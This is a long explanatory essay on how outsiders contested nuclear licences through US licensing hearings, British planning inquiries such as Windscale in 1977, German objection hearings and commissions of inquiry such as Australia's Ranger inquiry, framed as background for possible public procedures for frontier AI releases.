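# Public inquiries and citizen challenges in nuclear licensing, and whether similar procedures could work for frontier AI

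## Nuclear licences and the ways outsiders could contest them

A nuclear licence is a government's permission to build or run a nuclear installation, such as a power station or a fuel factory. A regulator grants it to an applicant, the company or public body that wants the plant, after judging that the plant will meet the legal safety standard. In the United States that standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) describes it as the basis of all reactor licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over this work from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. A licence also comes with conditions, which bind the holder for as long as the plant runs.

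From the 1970s on, residents, local councils and campaign groups in Britain, the United States, West Germany and several Commonwealth countries contested plans for nuclear plants and uranium mines. The law gave them very different opportunities to do so. The value of these opportunities depended on who had standing (a legally recognised interest that allows someone to take part), what evidence challengers could obtain, and what their participation changed. The same questions would arise if outsiders were to contest the release of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in a similar way.

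### The stages of a licence

The American reactors that people fought over in the 1970s and 1980s needed two permissions, one to build and one to operate. The company picked the site. The NRC only judges whether a company's choice is acceptable and has never picked a site itself, as GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, a guide for reactor developers, notes.

To get a construction permit, the applicant submitted a Safety Analysis Report and an assessment of the environmental impact. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the Safety Analysis Report contains the reactor's design, data on the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. The NRC's staff first checked that the application was complete enough to review. They then examined the surrounding population, the geology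 and weather, the design, the plant's likely response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications, routine radioactive discharges and the emergency plans. They published their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report and an environmental impact statement. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave its own opinion to the five commissioners who head the agency.

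For the operating licence, the applicant submitted a Final Safety Analysis Report on the finished design, along with what the NRC calls technical specifications, which include the safety limits for running the plant. The staff and advisory committee reviewed the application again. By then, as Tyson Smith noted in a 2008 account of the system, the company had completed or nearly completed the plant. This left challengers in an awkward position, because the unfinished design gave them less to contest at the first stage, and by the time the details were available, the plant was built or nearly built and most of the money had been spent.

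In 1989 the NRC added another route, the combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The licence lists inspections and tests that the plant must pass, and shortly before fuel loading an outsider can request a hearing only on whether the plant meets those requirements. A company can also get approval for a site before choosing a reactor, or for a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. The hearing on the combined licence cannot reopen issues settled by those earlier approvals. Someone who doubts a design may therefore have to object years before a company proposes to build it near their home.

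Britain splits the approval of a nuclear plant between authorities. LexisNexis' *Planning issues in nuclear projects* describes planning consent, permission to build the plant in a particular place, as separate from the nuclear site licence and the environmental permits. The big hearings were part of the planning process. Objectors could raise safety there, but the nuclear safety regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decided on the site licence separately.

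In Germany, applications for a nuclear licence go to the authority of the federal state (*Land*) where the plant will stand. That authority usually hires outside technical organisations to evaluate the application but may disagree with them, according to *Application procedure and assessment*, a page on the federal and state governments' nuclear safety portal. It can also license a plant in parts, after a preliminary finding that the whole plant will qualify. Germany has issued no licence for a new commercial nuclear power plant since 2002, according to another page on the portal, *Licensing procedure (Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act)*, but major changes to existing plants still need a licence.

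### What a safety case is

British regulators ask for a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors work from, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The argument starts from claims, for example that the reactor will stay cool if the grid fails. The argument for that claim might be that diesel generators start automatically and that any one of them can power the pumps. The evidence would then be test records for the generators and calculations of how much power the pumps draw. Anyone who wants to dispute the claim can look for a weakness in the argument or the evidence.

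Under a checklist of rules, the regulator writes the requirements in advance and the applicant shows that the plant meets each one. With a safety case, the applicant has to explain why this particular plant is safe, which includes finding hazards that no rule covers. ONR tells its inspectors that most British licence conditions set a goal and leave the means to the operator. One condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The operator also has a general legal duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and the safety case has to show that it has done so. ONR expects the operator to point out where its own case is optimistic, uncertain or weak.

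American practice is closer to the checklist, since NRC staff ask whether a design meets the applicable regulations. It differs from British practice only in degree, because the Safety Analysis Report includes an analysis of accidents similar to one in a British safety case. Rules give an outside challenger a definite standard to cite, but they also protect an applicant who has complied with a bad rule. With a safety case, the challenger can attack any assumption, but must read and understand a very large technical argument, and the word "adequate" leaves the regulator a good deal of discretion.

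The operator writes and owns the safety case, with good reason, since it knows the plant and has to run it by the document. But this means that the party with most to gain from a favourable answer does the analysis. ONR's guide has an appendix on the shortcomings of the safety case in the Nimrod accident, in which a British military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. ONR explained in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it had rewritten the guide partly to turn safety cases back into working documents, rather than paperwork that operators produce mainly for the regulator. Length and completeness are poor signs that a case is sound. Early cases are also harder to judge, because ONR accepts that a safety case at the early design stage will consist largely of intentions and principles, and it expects fully developed arguments and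 evidence only for operation.

### Four forms of challenge

The main forms that outsiders used differ most in who makes the decision after hearing them.

| Form | Who convenes it | Who presides | Who decides | Does the outcome bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British planning inquiry | The responsible minister | An inspector, whom the minister appoints | The minister | The inspector's recommendation does not; the minister's decision does |
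| US licensing board hearing | The NRC (the AEC before 1975) | Usually one lawyer and two technical experts | The board, on the points in dispute | Yes, unless the commissioners or a court overturn it |
| German objection hearing | The licensing authority of the *Land* | An official of that authority | The same authority | The hearing produces no ruling; the authority must deal with the objections in its reasons |
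| Commission of inquiry | A national or provincial government | One or more commissioners, often with a judge in the chair | The government | No |

**The British planning inquiry.** A minister calls the inquiry and appoints an inspector, who hears the applicant and the objectors, writes a report and recommends a decision. For the Sizewell B power station in Suffolk, the minister chose Sir Frank Layfield, a senior barrister. The same announcement, in Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, lists matters for the inquiry, including waste management, fisheries, local jobs, transport and coast protection. After Layfield reported, an MP asked whether the Energy Secretary would wait for a consultation that the report recommended. A junior minister declined to answer because the Energy Secretary had a "quasi-judicial role" and could not properly comment on the report before deciding (Hansard,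 1987). The Energy Secretary had to act somewhat like a judge in the case while remaining a member of the government.

The minister was also free to disagree with the inspector, and a later minister did. For the neighbouring Sizewell C, a 2008 planning law had replaced the inspector with a panel of examiners, who examined the application for six months in 2021. They recommended refusal unless the applicant could resolve how the plant would get its water, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Grant of Development Consent for Sizewell C* (2022), a notice from the applicant's own barristers. The government gave consent anyway (ITV News, *Sizewell C*, 2022). The campaign group Together Against Sizewell C then challenged the decision in the High Court, where Holgate (2023) decided the case, *Together Against Sizewell C v SS BEIS*. In such a case, the court decides whether the minister acted lawfully,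 not whether the plant is a good idea.

**The US licensing board hearing** is the most like a trial of the four forms. Anyone may give the board a statement, but a person who wants to argue the case must petition to become an intervenor, a full party to the proceeding. Intervenors submit contentions, or specific challenges to the application, and the board hears only those it admits. The judges work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but are independent of the staff who reviewed the application, and the commissioners hear appeals from their decisions. This is the only one of the four forms in which people who hear the evidence, and had no part in reviewing the application, can rule on it.

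In Germany, the licensing authority announces the project and displays the application, the safety report and a plain-language summary for two months, at its own office and near the site. *Public consultation*, on the German government portal, describes this as a way for citizens to assert their interests directly. Objections must arrive within the two months, and the authority excludes later ones, with a narrow exception for those based on private legal rights. At least a month after the deadline, it holds a hearing to discuss the objections with the applicant and the objectors.

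The 2006 version of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Atomrechtliche Verfahrensverordnung* (1977), the ordinance on nuclear licensing procedure, gives the authority tight control over the hearing. The hearing is not open to the general public. An official of the authority chairs it, decides who may attend besides the applicant and the objectors, sets speaking times and can have people removed. The authority must give written reasons for its decision and show in them how it treated the objections, so objectors get an answer, but from the same body that decides on the licence. German authorities still use the procedure. The Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium's *Gliederung zur Erörterung der Einwendungen* (2024), the agenda for a November 2024 hearing on a fuel factory at Lingen, begins with complaints about the procedure itself and later covers drones, armour-piercing weapons and the deliberate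 crash of an airliner.

In a **commission of inquiry**, a government appoints commissioners and writes their terms of reference, which can be much wider than a single plant. A commission might consider whether a country should mine uranium, or whether it needs nuclear power at all. It takes evidence, usually with the power to summon witnesses, and then reports. The government can adopt all of the report, some of it or none. A commission's strength is that it can sit before a government or a company has committed itself.

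### Contested and mandatory hearings

Unlike the others, the American system also distinguishes between contested hearings, which take place when someone objects and the board admits the objection, and mandatory hearings, which take place whether or not anyone objects. In the two-step system, every construction permit needed a hearing, but an operating licence needed one only if someone whose interests the licence might affect asked for a hearing.

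Congress introduced the mandatory hearing in 1957. The AEC was then both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and members of Congress worried that it wasn't licensing reactors openly enough. The law required only that the agency "hold a hearing". For decades the agency chose to use the hearing to check whether its staff had done enough. Even when nobody contested the permit, judges or commissioners went over the staff's completed review and asked whether it supported the permit.

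That ended in June 2026. Under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the agency's staff now run the mandatory hearing as a public meeting about 30 days after they accept an application for review. Members of the public get up to three hours in total for comments and questions, with five minutes per turn. The NRC argues that the worries of 1957 no longer apply because Congress abolished the AEC in the 1970s and gave promotion and regulation to different agencies, the industry is mature, and the documents are online. It also says the previous format gave the public no chance to take part.

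The last point is fair, and people near a site can now ask questions while the answers might still influence the review. But the meeting takes place before the staff have reached conclusions that a speaker could test. Outsiders can still request a contested hearing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the NRC set itself a target of about a year for most of these hearings. Before 2026, someone outside the staff had to examine the case for a construction permit even if no neighbours took part. Now a board takes up a safety question only after an outsider has found it, framed it as a contention and persuaded the board to admit it.

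## What an inquiry is asked to decide: Windscale, 1977

In a British public inquiry, the minister decides what the inspector must examine, and the inspector decides what the evidence has to prove. Both choices mattered at Windscale, the nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast now known as Sellafield, where an application for planning permission led to 100 days of argument about nuclear weapons, terrorism, cancer and future energy supplies.

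The applicant, state-owned British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), wanted to build the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP). In *The Windscale Inquiry*, the inspector, Parker (1978), explained that fuel leaving a reactor is still about 97 per cent uranium, with up to 1 per cent plutonium and 2 to 3 per cent highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the three. The uranium and plutonium can then be used in new fuel, but the plutonium can also be used in bombs. BNFL already reprocessed metal fuel from Britain's oldest nuclear power stations, the Magnox reactors. THORP would reprocess up to 1,200 tonnes a year of oxide fuel from newer reactors, with about half of its capacity for foreign customers.

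### How a county planning matter became a national one

BNFL announced its plans in late 1974 and defended them at two public debates in the winter of 1975–76. In March 1976 the government agreed to let the company take on more foreign fuel. BNFL did not apply for planning permission until that June, so ministers had approved the extra foreign business before any inquiry into the plant.

Cumbria County Council's planning committee was in favour of approving the application, but in November 1976 it referred the case to Peter Shore, the Environment Secretary, as a departure from the county's development plan. The next month a leak of radioactive water from a silo at Windscale received what Greenhalgh called "sensational publicity" in *After Parker*, his 1978 defence of the inquiry. Greenhalgh was a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, an industry body. On 22 December Shore announced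 that he would call in the application, which meant that he would decide it instead of the council.

Shore gave MPs his reasons in a March 1978 debate, published in the UK Parliament's official record. He had doubted that he or the council knew enough to make a reasoned decision. He also believed that major nuclear developments needed public scrutiny, in which ordinary citizens and experts from outside the nuclear agencies could be heard. BNFL, the Japanese government and many trade unions had not welcomed the delay.

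Much of the agenda came from a 1976 report by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, chaired by the physicist Sir Brian Flowers. In the Flowers report, the commission considered the security risks small at the industry's size at the time. It worried about a "plutonium economy" perhaps fifty years ahead, in which Britain depended on plutonium for its energy. The commission thought it credible that an illicit group could build a crude bomb, and feared that surveillance to prevent this would grow gradually until the country could not do without it. It also opposed any commitment to a large nuclear programme until someone had solved the problem of waste. Parker nevertheless listed Flowers among those who favoured the industry's continued growth.

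Shore's formal statement of the relevant matters had six points. Four were the usual stuff of planning: amenity, traffic, jobs and housing. One concerned radioactive discharges and the laws that controlled them. The other covered public safety and "other aspects of the national interest", which was wide enough to admit almost anything. Parker reduced all this to three questions:

1. Should Britain reprocess oxide fuel from its own reactors at all?
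2. If so, should it do so at Windscale?
3. If so, should the plant be about twice the size Britain needed, so that it could also take foreign fuel?

He did not ask whether Britain should have nuclear power or build fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The civil industry had long expected to use the plutonium from reprocessing in these reactors. He let witnesses speak about both questions, but their evidence counted only if it affected one of the three answers. BNFL was also asking only for outline permission, which is agreement in principle before the detailed design exists.

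### The hearing

The inquiry opened in Whitehaven, near the site, on 14 June 1977 and closed on 4 November. Parker, a High Court judge, heard 146 witnesses and received about 1,500 documents. Witnesses gave evidence on oath and then faced cross-examination, and barristers represented the main parties. According to BNFL's count, as reported by Greenhalgh, the company took 30 days and called 17 witnesses, while the objectors took 40 days and called 84.

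Friends of the Earth wanted the decision put off for at least ten years. Other objectors included the Town and Country Planning Association, the Isle of Man government, a local coalition called Network for Nuclear Concern, and Windscale Appeal, which formed only after Shore's announcement and had to raise its own money.

Parker, the judge, had two expert assessors: Sir Frederick Warner, a chemical engineer, and Sir Edward Pochin, a specialist in the effects of radiation. One objector complained that both had links with the nuclear industry. Parker found the complaint hard to understand, given their work on pollution and radiation protection. But Pochin had chaired the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the scientific body that recommends radiation limits. Several objectors argued that those limits were too lax and that the commission chose its own members. They could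 reasonably object to his role as an assessor even if they did not doubt his honesty.

Parker, the judge, had measurements taken as well as hearing the two sides. When an objector suggested that radioactive tritium might be building up in the lakes that supplied Manchester, he had the water tested, and the highest reading was about 1/15,000 of the permitted level. He also had the air sampled for a month at Ravenglass, a village beside contaminated mudflats, after the parties had agreed on a method. Seventeen local volunteers had their bodies scanned for radioactive caesium from fish, and the highest reading corresponded to about 8 per cent of the ICRP limit. Parker accepted that such short tests could not measure anyone's annual exposure, but they could reveal large errors in the official estimates, and none did.

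### Weapons, waste and need

Friends of the Earth argued that THORP would help nuclear weapons spread, because BNFL would return separated plutonium to countries that had no bomb, and these countries could then build one before diplomats had time to react. In April 1977 President Carter had put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely for similar reasons. BNFL replied that its customers would build their own reprocessing plants if Britain refused to do the work.

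Much of this argument was about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who gave evidence for Friends of the Earth, read it as forbidding the supply of anything that could go into a weapon without timely warning. Parker pointed out that the treaty also promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and that in 1970 nearly everyone took this to include plutonium. When Parker questioned him, Friends of the Earth's leading witness, Walter Patterson, agreed that withholding plutonium would breach the spirit of that promise. Parker then said that he could not assess whether returning plutonium was riskier than refusing to, and that this was for the government to judge. Yet in the same paragraph he concluded that permission would tend to prevent the spread of weapons, which depends on the comparison he had just said he could not make.

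Parker treated the Flowers report's warning about a plutonium economy more narrowly. Objectors wanted a separate inquiry into policing and civil liberties before any decision on THORP. He refused, reasoning that THORP alone did not commit Britain to relying on plutonium and that the country could hold that inquiry when such a commitment came up. He admitted that the plant would make a larger commitment somewhat more likely. But the Flowers commission had feared a gradual process with no single moment of commitment, and an inquiry into one plant at a time is badly suited to that risk.

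The objectors won the important point that THORP was not needed to keep the fast breeder option open, because Magnox fuel would supply enough plutonium for the first eight fast breeders. The case for building THORP soon then depended largely on whether oxide fuel could be stored safely in the meantime. The Flowers report had stated that such fuel could stay in ponds for a few decades, apparently on evidence from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The inquiry checked and found that the Authority had given no such evidence. New tests on fuel from a British prototype reactor found corrosion that could pierce the steel casing after three or four years in a pond.

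This also affected the cost comparison. BNFL put the price of reprocessing at £260,000 per tonne, or £200,000 after deducting the value of the recovered uranium. Dry storage would cost £225,000 and pond storage £150,000. Reprocessing was therefore cheaper than storage only if the ponds were unsuitable or if, as Parker assumed, Britain would eventually have to reprocess the stored fuel anyway.

BNFL had brought no detailed financial analysis to the inquiry, and produced these figures only after objectors pressed for them. Peter Chapman, an energy researcher who gave evidence for Friends of the Earth, replied in October with a calculation that put THORP's running costs at £123,000 per tonne. On day 98, after the objectors had finished their closing speeches, BNFL answered that this figure was about five times too high. Although the inquiry relied heavily on cross-examination and this was one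 of its main financial disputes, nobody cross-examined either side on these papers. Parker preferred BNFL's figure, partly because it agreed with earlier sworn evidence from BNFL's managing director.

The judge's strongest argument for reprocessing was that it would leave much less plutonium in the waste. If Britain buried spent fuel containing 100 tonnes of plutonium, radioactive decay would take about 244,000 years to reduce the plutonium to a tenth of a tonne. Reprocessing would leave only a tenth of a tonne in the waste from the start. But the separated plutonium would still exist, so later generations would benefit only if reactors used it up.

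### Alice Stewart and the Hanford workers

The scientific claim that the inquiry examined most closely concerned deaths among workers at Hanford, the American plutonium site. Alice Stewart, who gave evidence for the Town and Country Planning Association, had studied these deaths with Thomas Mancuso and George Kneale. They concluded that low doses of radiation might cause up to 20 times as many cancers as the accepted estimates implied. A witness from the National Radiological Protection Board, the government's adviser on radiation, agreed that this would seriously change the assessment of the risk if they were right.

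An early clue in the study was that workers with some radiation exposure made up a larger share of the cancer deaths than of the other deaths. Ethel Gilbert, an American researcher, had divided the same workers by length of employment, and the difference disappeared:

| Exposed workers as a share of | Cancer deaths | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 66.0% | 61.1% |
| Deaths among those employed under two years | 33.9% | 33.9% |
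| Deaths among those employed two years or more | 87.4% | 87.6% |

In cross-examination, Stewart said that Gilbert must have made an arithmetical error, since two such different totals could not break down into nearly identical parts. They can, because each total is an average of the two groups below it, weighted by their size. If long-serving workers accounted for 60 per cent of the cancer deaths, the first total is 0.4 × 33.9 + 0.6 × 87.4, or 66.0. If they accounted for only about 51 per cent of the other deaths, the second total is about 61. Parker worked through the algebra himself and asked for a new version of the table. Stewart supplied it on the last day, and it confirmed Gilbert's result.

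Stewart's team also reported a correlation between dose and deaths from cancer. Kneale agreed in cross-examination that the result would not have been statistically significant if a single man in the highest dose group had lived past his 70th birthday. The judge found the result unconvincing, though he acknowledged that he might be "flying in the face of statistical theory". Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and witness for the same association, did not accept the study's results either.

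Cross-examination was good at finding mistakes here, but it could not establish how dangerous low doses are. Gilbert's table compares workers with some exposure to workers with none, so it cannot rule out an effect of larger doses, and a fragile correlation is weak evidence either way. By this stage Parker was asking whether the accepted estimates were so wrong that nobody could run THORP at tolerable levels. That left the objectors to overturn the estimates, though he could have asked BNFL to show that they were sound.

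He also thought he did not need to settle the matter. If every serious dispute among experts justified a delay, he argued, there would never be a decision. If Stewart proved right, the authorities would tighten the limits, and THORP would have to meet them or not run. This is a good answer on safety but a weaker argument for starting at once, because a regulator who tightens the rules after construction has to do so against a company and a government with a great deal of money at stake. Objectors at Sizewell B later faced a similar gap between planning permission and safety approval.

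### What Parker recommended

Parker answered yes to all three questions and recommended permission "without delay", subject to a limit of 1,200 tonnes a year. Another condition required BNFL to give the county council its monitoring results and reports of incidents.

He did not side with BNFL on everything. He wrote that it had acted too late on caesium discharges to the Irish Sea, which rose from about 12,000 curies in 1969 to more than 141,000 in 1975. He wanted a separate limit for each important radioactive substance, one inspectorate for all discharges, and an independent check on security. He also noticed, as the objectors had not, that the law gave a company the right to a hearing before the authorities changed its discharge limits but gave local councils no such right, and he recommended treating the two equally. The inquiry also discovered, through a retired district nurse's evidence,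 that some people with duties under Windscale's emergency plan did not know they had any.

### The argument over the report

Before the inquiry closed, Friends of the Earth's barrister praised the tribunal's integrity and independence. After the inquiry's report came out, the group accused the judge of "a marked asymmetry of judgement", saying that he accepted BNFL could do new and difficult things but dismissed the objectors' proposals as unproven. Seventeen of the objectors' witnesses wrote to *The Times* that he had misunderstood, distorted or ignored their evidence.

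Greenhalgh replied that an inspector's report is meant to set out the reasons for a judgement, not to summarise both sides, and that a judge who has to choose will prefer one side's evidence. Arthur Palmer, an MP, suspected that the same critics would have applauded the judge if he had found for them.

The report gives some support to both views. Parker listed 17 objections near the beginning and accepted several of them. But he dismissed the evidence of one of the two main financial witnesses against BNFL in two sentences, without describing it. He also chose not to set out the evidence on alternative energy sources in detail, because their contribution was uncertain. He was uneven in how he treated a possible expansion of nuclear power. He counted the possibility that Britain might need more of it in favour of THORP, because he thought the country should keep its nuclear industry able to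 expand, but he left the dangers of expansion to a later inquiry. He could defend this by arguing that keeping an option open is not the same as taking it, but the objectors' case was that such options are hard to give up.

Brian Wynne, who had represented Network for Nuclear Concern at the inquiry, took the criticism further in his 1982 book *Rationality and Ritual*. He argued that the inquiry was a ritual that presented a political choice as the discovery of facts. For many objectors, the real issue was whether they could trust the institutions that would run and regulate the plant for decades. A court-like hearing tends to turn that question into an accusation of dishonesty or incompetence, which the judge then finds unproven. The report treats the matter this way, under the heading of the authorities' "quality and integrity".

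David Pearce, an economist who led a study of the inquiry, proposed that future inquiry panels include people with opposing views and be free to give conflicting advice. Greenhalgh preferred to have the inquiry establish the facts and leave the value judgments to Parliament. But MPs would then rely on the inspector's report for the facts, including what each choice of values would involve. If the report left out much of the losing side's case, MPs would have less to debate.

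### Parliament's decision and THORP's record

Shore would normally have decided the application alone, but he gave Parliament a say by using a special development order, which grants planning permission through a legal instrument that MPs can debate and vote on. He told the Commons that he accepted the findings on discharges, accidents, storage and waste, and that the plant would not in itself significantly interfere with civil liberties. According to Greenhalgh, MPs backed the project by 186 votes to 56 in March 1978 and by 224 to 80 in May.

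THORP ran from 1994 to 2018. Its record compares with the expectations of 1977 as follows:

| | Expectation at the inquiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 1987 at the earliest | 1994 |
| Output | About 600 tonnes a year for the first ten years | About 9,300 tonnes in 24 years, or under 400 a year |
| Uranium price | Might well double by 2000, from under $40 a pound | Under $10 a pound in 2000 |
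| Fast breeder reactors | Eight by 2001, in a programme BNFL suggested | None |
| Separated plutonium | Reactors could use it and shrink the stock | A stock of about 140 tonnes, most of it British |
| Fatal cancers per million man-rem (a measure of a population's total dose) | 100 | About 500, by the ICRP's 1990 estimate |

BNFL was right about the foreign business. Customers signed up, and their advance payments covered much of the construction cost. But the wider case for the plant depended on Britain needing the plutonium, or at least using it, and it did neither. In 2025 the government decided to put the British-owned stock into a solid form for eventual burial. That removes much of the benefit to later generations to which the judge had given great weight.

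The ponds turned out better than he expected. Sellafield now stores the remaining fuel from Britain's gas-cooled reactors under water for the long term, with an added alkali to prevent corrosion. In 1977, the scientist who reported the corrosion tests had said that a different water treatment might change the result.

The ICRP later raised its estimate of radiation risk, as Stewart had argued it should, but by a factor of five rather than twenty, and mainly because of new work on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also cut its limit for members of the public from 500 to 100 millirem a year. BNFL had told the inquiry that it would keep public doses from reprocessing to about 50 millirem, so the margin Parker relied on was just large enough.

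In THORP's most serious accident, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. Staff found the leak in 2005, after it had gone unnoticed for months, but none of the fuel escaped from the building. The judge had warned in 1978 that BNFL needed to do more to make sure its staff followed and rehearsed their procedures.

By 1993 the plant was finished but not yet running, and the economic case for it looked much weaker. Objectors asked for a second inquiry into whether Britain still needed the plant. Ministers refused. Greenpeace and Lancashire County Council challenged the refusal in the High Court and lost in March 1994.

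## Inquiries held before a policy is fixed: Australia, Canada and New Zealand

At Windscale, objectors who wanted to argue about nuclear power itself had to do so within an inquiry into a planning application for one plant. A commission of inquiry is meant to avoid this problem by starting earlier and having wider terms of reference. Its members can also travel to the places affected.

Six commissions took up nuclear power or uranium mining in this way:

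| Inquiry and chair | Dates | Question in the terms of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger, Australia (Russell Fox) | 1975–77 | The environmental aspects of one proposed uranium mine |
| Ontario (Arthur Porter) | 1975–80 | How the provincial power company should plan for 1983–93 and after |
| New Zealand (Sir Thaddeus McCarthy) | 1976–78 | The likely consequences of a nuclear power programme |
| Cluff Lake, Saskatchewan (Edward Bayda) | 1977–78 | Whether one uranium mine should open, and whether the industry should expand |
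| British Columbia (David Bates) | 1979–80 | Whether the rules on uranium mining protected health and the environment |
| South Australia (Kevin Scarce) | 2015–16 | Whether the state should do more in mining, fuel processing, nuclear power or waste storage |

### How the Ranger inquiry grew

The Ranger deposit is in Australia's Northern Territory, about 230 kilometres east of Darwin. Its traditional owners are the Mirrar-Gundjehmi people, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Executive Summary* (1999) of a later inquiry into a neighbouring mine. The applicants were a private company, Ranger Uranium Mines, and the government's own Australian Atomic Energy Commission. In July 1975 the Labor government appointed three commissioners under a new environmental law: a judge (Fox), a civil engineer and a professor of preventive medicine.

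Their terms covered only this mine, and the company's environmental impact statement did not discuss what would happen to the uranium after export. But many people wrote in to argue that the nuclear industry was too dangerous for Australia to supply at all. Fox, Kelleher and Kerr (1976) report in *Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry First Report* that they told the applicants they were inclined to consider this argument and asked whether anyone thought they had no power to do so. Nobody did. The objections thus widened the inquiry from one mine to whether Australia should sell uranium.

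The hearings began in Sydney in September 1975 and moved to five other cities and towns and to Mudginberri, a cattle station near the proposed mine. Over 121 days, the commissioners heard 303 witnesses, nearly all of whom had asked to appear. Witnesses gave evidence on oath, almost entirely in public, and any of them could ask for permission to cross-examine another. The law recognised only the applicants as parties, so the commissioners themselves gave party status to others, including Friends of the Earth, two conservation bodies, two Aboriginal councils and two other companies. They later declined to recommend that the government pay the non-profit groups' costs.

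The commissioners said that many opponents had wildly exaggerated the dangers, but the commissioners were more surprised by the lack of objectivity among supporters, "including distinguished scientists". They also said that a few government officials had been reluctant to tell them important things.

### Whether to sell uranium

The first report, of October 1976, dealt with five dangers. Fox and colleagues found that the hazards of mining and of running reactors, if properly regulated, did not justify a refusal to sell. Nuclear waste and terrorism did not justify one either, though both needed watching. They said Australia might have to restrict or end its sales if nobody had a satisfactory way to dispose of waste within a few years.

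The fifth danger was the spread of nuclear weapons, which the commissioners called the most serious hazard. They found that the nuclear power industry was "unintentionally contributing to an increased risk of nuclear war". They still rejected a permanent ban on uranium sales, because it would probably not stop other countries from building reactors and they believed it would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology.

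The remaining options were to start mining under strict controls or to put off the decision for several years. A delay might push other governments to improve their safeguards and would allow time for progress on waste. It would also do buyers little harm, since Japan, the most likely customer, had contracts for all the uranium it needed until 1985. But selling uranium might give Australia more say over how other countries used it. A two-year delay could cost Australia tens of millions of dollars, or almost nothing if prices rose in the meantime. The commissioners found no compelling reason to prefer either option and wanted Parliament to settle the questions about weapons after a public debate.

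The commissioners thought their findings of fact might be more useful than their recommendations. They also chose not to disclose where their own values differed, in case people sided with individual commissioners instead of thinking about the issues. This modest view of their role suited their belief that the final decision belonged to ordinary people. But it left the main question open after eleven months of hearings, and each side could read the report its own way. Australian Left Review's *What the Fox Report Really Said* argued that the report was "anything but the green light" that mining interests had taken it for.

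### Aboriginal land

The second report, of May 1977, covered the mine itself. While the commissioners were working on it, Parliament passed a law that let Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory claim title to their traditional land. The law also let Aboriginal landowners refuse most new mining, but Parliament exempted Ranger. The commissioners had to decide the area's land claim, and they recommended that the traditional owners receive title.

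The Aboriginal owners of the land opposed the mine. In *Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry Second Report*, Fox, Kelleher and Kerr (1977) accepted that plans were well advanced before anyone gave Aboriginal people an adequate hearing, and that many of them thought opposition was futile. The inquiry members could not say that mining would benefit Aboriginal people. They also saw no room for compromise, because a government could only treat the opposition as conclusive or set it aside. They concluded that "their opposition should not be allowed to prevail". They acknowledged that they were "a tribunal of white men" and that others might think it arrogant of them to try to define a reasonable settlement.

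In return they proposed a long list of protections. The Aboriginal land would form part of a large national park, Kakadu. Mines would open one at a time, starting with Ranger, and a third deposit, Koongarra, would not be mined for now. The company would have to put its tailings, the radioactive residue left after milling, back into the pits. A new official, the Supervising Scientist, would coordinate research and monitoring, and the Northern Land Council, which represented Aboriginal landowners, would be able to go to court to prevent damage. The commissioners warned the government not to change any part of this unless the alternative would clearly serve the same purpose.

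### What the government took from the reports

Fraser (1977), in *Uranium-Australia's Decision*, told Parliament in August that mining could go ahead. He had become prime minister after Labor lost office in late 1975. He accepted most of the recommendations, including the park and the land title, and his export rules were in some respects stricter than the commissioners had asked for. He also made Fox his adviser on the spread of nuclear weapons.

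Fraser used the first report more selectively. He quoted its finding that the waste problem did not justify refusing to sell uranium, but left out its warning that sales might have to stop if nobody solved that problem. He did not mention that the commissioners also wanted export policy to limit the expansion of nuclear power, and argued instead that Australia had an obligation to supply an energy-deficient world. On the question the commissioners had left open, he reasoned that only a country that sold uranium could influence the safeguards, an argument they had described fairly but not endorsed. The danger of nuclear weapons thus became his main argument for exporting at once.

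Fraser departed from the second report partly because the inquiry had come too late. In October 1975, three months after appointing the commission, the Labor government had signed an agreement with the Ranger companies. Fraser thought it wrong to break his predecessors' contract, so he kept the whole project area of 83 square kilometres out of the park, although the commissioners had wanted to exclude only the smaller mining lease. He also licensed the mine under a law they had advised against using, for the same reason. In addition, he refused to set an order for developing the mines and kept Koongarra out of the park.

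Ranger operated from 1980 to 2021. The local protections proved fairly durable. Kakadu became one of Australia's best-known parks. In 1978 Parliament created the Supervising Scientist and gave the land council the right to go to court, and the company returned the tailings to the pits. The national safeguards were less durable. The government set up an advisory council on uranium, as Fox and colleagues had recommended, but it lasted only until 1983, according to a later review by the Parliament of Australia. The rule against selling uranium to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted until 2014, when Australia agreed to supply India.

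In 2005, after years of protest, the Mirrar-Gundjehmi won a veto from the mining company over the neighbouring deposit, Jabiluka, and nobody has mined there.

### Forecasts on trial: New Zealand and Ontario

In New Zealand, the state electricity department wanted a "decision in principle" in favour of nuclear power by about 1977. About 333,000 people, in a country of three million, signed a petition against nuclear power. The government asked the Royal Commission on Nuclear Power Generation in New Zealand (1978) only about the consequences of a nuclear programme. With ministers' encouragement, the commission read its terms of reference broadly and decided that it made no sense to discuss consequences without asking whether the country needed nuclear power.

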